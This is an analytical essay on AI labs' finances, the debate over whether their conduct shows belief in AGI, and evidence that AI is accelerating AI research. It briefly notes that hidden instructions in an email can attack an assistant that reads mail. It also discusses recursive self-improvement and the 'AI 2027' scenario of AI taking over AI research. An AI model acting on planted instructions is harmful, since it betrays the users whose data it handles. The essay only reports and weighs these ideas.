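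Investors have also become more cautious. In late September OpenAI was aiming to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A month later it raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reports cited in *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron calls this extremely bad and notes that $11 billion would not pay for three months of OpenAI's computing.

The result was disappointing, but it is too early to say that OpenAI is "running dry". A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, and at that rate the money would last nearly three years. It might run out sooner, because OpenAI has been burning more than it planned and was having trouble raising a further $20 billion.

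OpenAI is acting as most companies would before a share offering. It wants employees to focus more on short-term revenue and less on adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). In March 2025 Altman had put a huge audience first, so the change shows how much the need for money now shapes OpenAI's choices. A lab might have that need because it had lost faith in AGI, or because AGI was costing more to build than it had expected.

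Anthropic's finances are much stronger. It raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, and on December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. Mowshowitz calculates that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its accounts also show a loss of about $80 billion, but this came from revaluing its convertible notes as the company's value rose.

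By contrast, Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in a single quarter. If losses showed what a lab believed, OpenAI and Anthropic would have very different expectations about AGI, but their leaders' forecasts give little sign of that. A lab may lose money because it expects AGI soon and is racing to build it, but a lab that has given up on AGI may lose just as much by charging too little for a chatbot. To learn what a lab believes, we would need to know what it spent the money on and what it turned down.

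### Zitron's forecasts

Readers often rely on Zitron because he appears to have gone through the numbers. Luu tested that reputation in 2026 by checking Zitron's past predictions. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list, without specifying right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts. After dropping unfalsifiable predictions and correcting some that ChatGPT had misread, Luu scored only those whose outcome was already known.

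Zitron's predictions did poorly. He had said that even $10 billion was an implausible price for Cursor, which sold for six times that. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He said the AI bubble would burst no "later than Q2 2026". In 2024 he argued that AI could not get much better because models would keep making things up. Luu replies that programmers could already reduce such errors by having a model run and test its code until it worked.

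One of the mistakes directly affects Zitron's financial case. He added up Anthropic's 2025 revenue, got $3.6 billion, and suggested that the company's own figures were suspicious. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, found that Zitron's spreadsheet left out some days, counted others twice and treated two months as one. Correcting these errors made the total consistent with Anthropic's figures.

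Luu's review has weaknesses too. Luu did the scoring alone, was openly exasperated by Zitron's work, and expected the review to contain several errors. Luu also left out a prediction that came true, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because Luu considered it almost certain from the start. That is reasonable, but Zitron was right that OpenAI would remain dependent on investors. In February 2026, the company announced $110 billion of new investment.

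Zitron's current position is harder to check because he gave no date. In November 2026 he wrote that "all of this ends when the money runs out", meaning that data centers will struggle to borrow and AI startups will lose their investors. In August, he had granted in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) that language models can be useful for speeding up small units of work, but called their cost inexcusable.

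Zitron's forecasting record is a good reason to distrust his own estimates, such as his figure for the cost of a Sora video, and to discount his confidence about what executives secretly think. It matters much less for the subscriber numbers and research costs, which he took from other people's reporting. It also doesn't refute Newport, who infers from the labs' ordinary business behavior that they don't believe in AGI, without using any of Zitron's forecasts. Even if all of Zitron's predictions had come true, he would still have to show that a lab expecting AGI would have set different prices, hired different people or paid for its chips another way.

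## Product work and task-by-task training

Newport and Zitron use the labs' conduct to judge what executives believe, while Narayanan and Kapoor, and separately the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, have used similar conduct to judge the technology. If a lab has to build an app around its model, or teach it office software one program at a time, that may show what the model can't yet do, even if everyone at the lab sincerely believes they are building AGI.

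### From a model to a product

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, argued that OpenAI was turning from a research lab into "something resembling a regular product company". They thought the boardroom fight over Altman in November 2023 was really about this change. If so, the change began nearly two years before Sora.

Narayanan and Kapoor approved, as their title suggests, because they thought the labs had neglected products and were correcting that mistake by acting more like software companies. They argued that ChatGPT's success had led AI companies to underestimate how far a demonstration is from a reliable product. OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT and eight to release one for Android, while Google and Microsoft pushed AI into everything without asking where it would help.

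Narayanan and Kapoor listed five obstacles to good consumer products: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. Their example for reliability is an AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time. It is capable of the task, but nobody would keep using it. A fraud detector can make many mistakes and still be useful if it beats the previous one, whereas people expect a consumer product to work every time. Reliability is even harder to achieve in tasks with several steps. If a trip needs five bookings and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right for only 59% of trips. They doubted that the techniques that got models to 90% would get them to 100%.

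Cost affects reliability because a cheap model can attempt a task many times. The price of a given level of capability had fallen more than a hundredfold in 18 months, and they acknowledged that cost might soon stop mattering for most uses. But extra attempts help much more when it is easy to tell which one succeeded. A programmer can test each attempt at a program, while a traveler may not discover a bad booking until they reach the airport.

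A useful AI travel agent would also need its user's emails, calendar and card details. People may refuse that kind of access. For example, Microsoft announced a feature that would take screenshots of users' PCs every few seconds to give its assistant a memory, but backed down after an outcry. An assistant that reads email is also open to attack, because a stranger can hide instructions for it in a message. And the user needs a way to catch an expensive mistake before paying for it, without approving every step.

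A better model would remove only some of these obstacles. AGI, on most definitions, would be at least as reliable as a competent employee, so it would not book the wrong city one time in ten. But users would still have to decide whether to let it read their mail, and somebody would still be liable for what it bought. A lab that expects AGI in three years therefore needs product designers now, to make an unreliable model usable, and will probably need some afterward. Nearly every lab would do this work whether or not it expected AGI, so the work is very weak evidence of what a lab expects.

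### What "normal technology" means

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products (innovation) and getting those products adopted (diffusion), and argue that the three happen at different speeds. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

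Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* split diffusion into early adoption and the later adaptation of organizations, and list what slows each stage. Products stall when they are capable but not yet reliable. Users then need time to learn them, and organizations and laws have to change, much as factories had to reorganize before they benefited from electricity. According to the slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

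When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant. They contrast their view with treating AI as something like a separate species. They reject forecasts of a sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Someone could accept everything they wrote about slow adoption and still disagree with these claims about the technology itself.

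By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had put more emphasis on how capable AI might become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, but still think human and organizational change will set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticize both people who ignore the trials and people who treat the length of trials as fixed and stop there.

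On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a lab with an extraordinarily capable model could still need a sales force for years. A lab with a mediocre model would need one too, so having a sales force isn't evidence of whether they are right. Knowing where work is held up at companies that use AI would be more useful.

### Slow customers or missing skills

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismissed slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that lacked the skills to be widely useful. He borrowed an argument from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel added that an AI worker could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and that a company with a good AI worker could start another copy instead of taking the risk of hiring a person.

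Patel also pointed to the labs' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimated that the labs made about a ten-thousandth of what they would if models could do the same work. The gap has since narrowed. At their late-2026 rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $117 billion a year, or about a 250th of $30 trillion in wages. Patel had expected the models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If low revenue showed that models lacked skills, this growth should count as evidence that they have gained some.

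The comparison with immigrants is good, but it doesn't entirely support Patel's argument. Even highly skilled foreign doctors often wait years for a license to practice. Companies also have long experience managing and insuring people, but very little managing and insuring AI. Still, a model that needed no more supervision than a good new hire would surely spread faster than factory electrification did.

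Software is the best place to test the two explanations, because programmers took up AI early and keep detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone increased the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the app marketplaces they checked, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise.

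Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code (C) and review (R) count equally, and both start at 1, then:

output = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without adding review raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the example shows how a huge improvement in one task can have little effect on the finished product.

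This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, with some reservations. The study dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover that autumn's models, and it leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the agents that work alone are designed so that they can't release software directly.

The AI's shortcomings may also be partly responsible for the human bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that after the companies adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Code as good as a careful programmer's should not have needed more revision. So Patel was probably right that missing skills explained part of the delay, and wrong to dismiss slow adoption altogether.

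### Why teach a model Excel?

Labs were paying other companies to build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that train a model by scoring its results. Some environments taught models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel's more original argument was that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

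Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this reply missed that people are worth employing because nobody has to build a new training program for each laboratory's slides and another for the next small task.

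This is a better argument than Newport's because a lab's decision to teach its models Excel, unlike its ads, might bear on how they learn.

The first half of the dilemma fails if the training pays for itself quickly. Suppose a lab spends $50 million on spreadsheet training that earns it an extra $10 million a month. The lab recovers the cost in five months. If a model that learns better makes the training obsolete after two years, the lab is still $190 million ahead. The spending would be a mistake only if the lab expected AGI within months.

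Patel considered a related reply, that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for each customer. He agreed that this made sense for common tools "like browsers and terminals", but argued that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. They do, but his main examples of what the labs were paying for were browsers and Excel, which are common tools. He also expected models' ability to learn on the job to develop gradually, perhaps taking five to ten years to match a person's. A model that learned on the job only moderately well would still benefit from knowing Excel beforehand.

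The argument from task-by-task training is harder to answer. People who expected AGI soon told Patel that the labs only had to train an AI good enough to do AI research, and that millions of copies of it could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel found this "super implausible", because an AI without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that human researchers had failed to solve for most of a century. He also pointed out that an automated researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so the plan doesn't explain why labs were teaching models such skills.

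Revenue explains why labs train models on product tasks. A lab might train its models on code for research and on slides for customers. But Patel was right that training on slides is not evidence that research automation is close.

### Patel's reversal

Eleven months later, Patel changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

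Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

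He thinks AI research suits these abilities even better. Mathematicians want theories that help them understand, while a lab mostly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, which it can measure. Much past progress also came from combining existing ideas. Patel cites a friend who works in AI and believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did.

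In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that current models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. But he expected that AI that was unusually good at research would make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting models would be much better at everything else.

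So he gave up the second half of the dilemma. On his new view, a lab whose models still need training on Excel can be close to AGI, because those models may be able to do the research that makes such training unnecessary. This is very close to the reply he had found so implausible.

### Whether research can speed itself up

The best evidence for the new view comes from inside Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,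 and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. They calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of that scenario. All of them now think that in 2027 an AI company will probably reach the point where it would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it might soon pass its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

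Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, though he accepts that some could still appear or that the estimates could be wrong. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion matters less to when AGI arrives. Hospitals and insurers may take decades to adopt AI, but AI research can speed up as soon as one lab adopts its own models. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay AGI mainly by limiting the lab's revenue or the experience its models get from real work.

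METR's public tests give more mixed evidence. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original results had shown horizons doubling every four months, which would multiply them by eight in a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

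The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours might really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

Ordinary work also seems much harder for AI than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance inside their own companies. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a problem for forecasts that assume AI can handle tasks as long at work as it can on tests, and it fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that a "growing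 chasm" separates checkable tasks from open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

The disagreement now depends largely on whether AI research is more like proving theorems or choosing which theorems are worth proving. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, argued that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. However, Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this counts directly against Patel's new view, though less so if people can keep supplying the measures while AI does the rest.

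Well-informed people still disagree about how much this matters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Both thought even 20% was high enough for society to need a plan.
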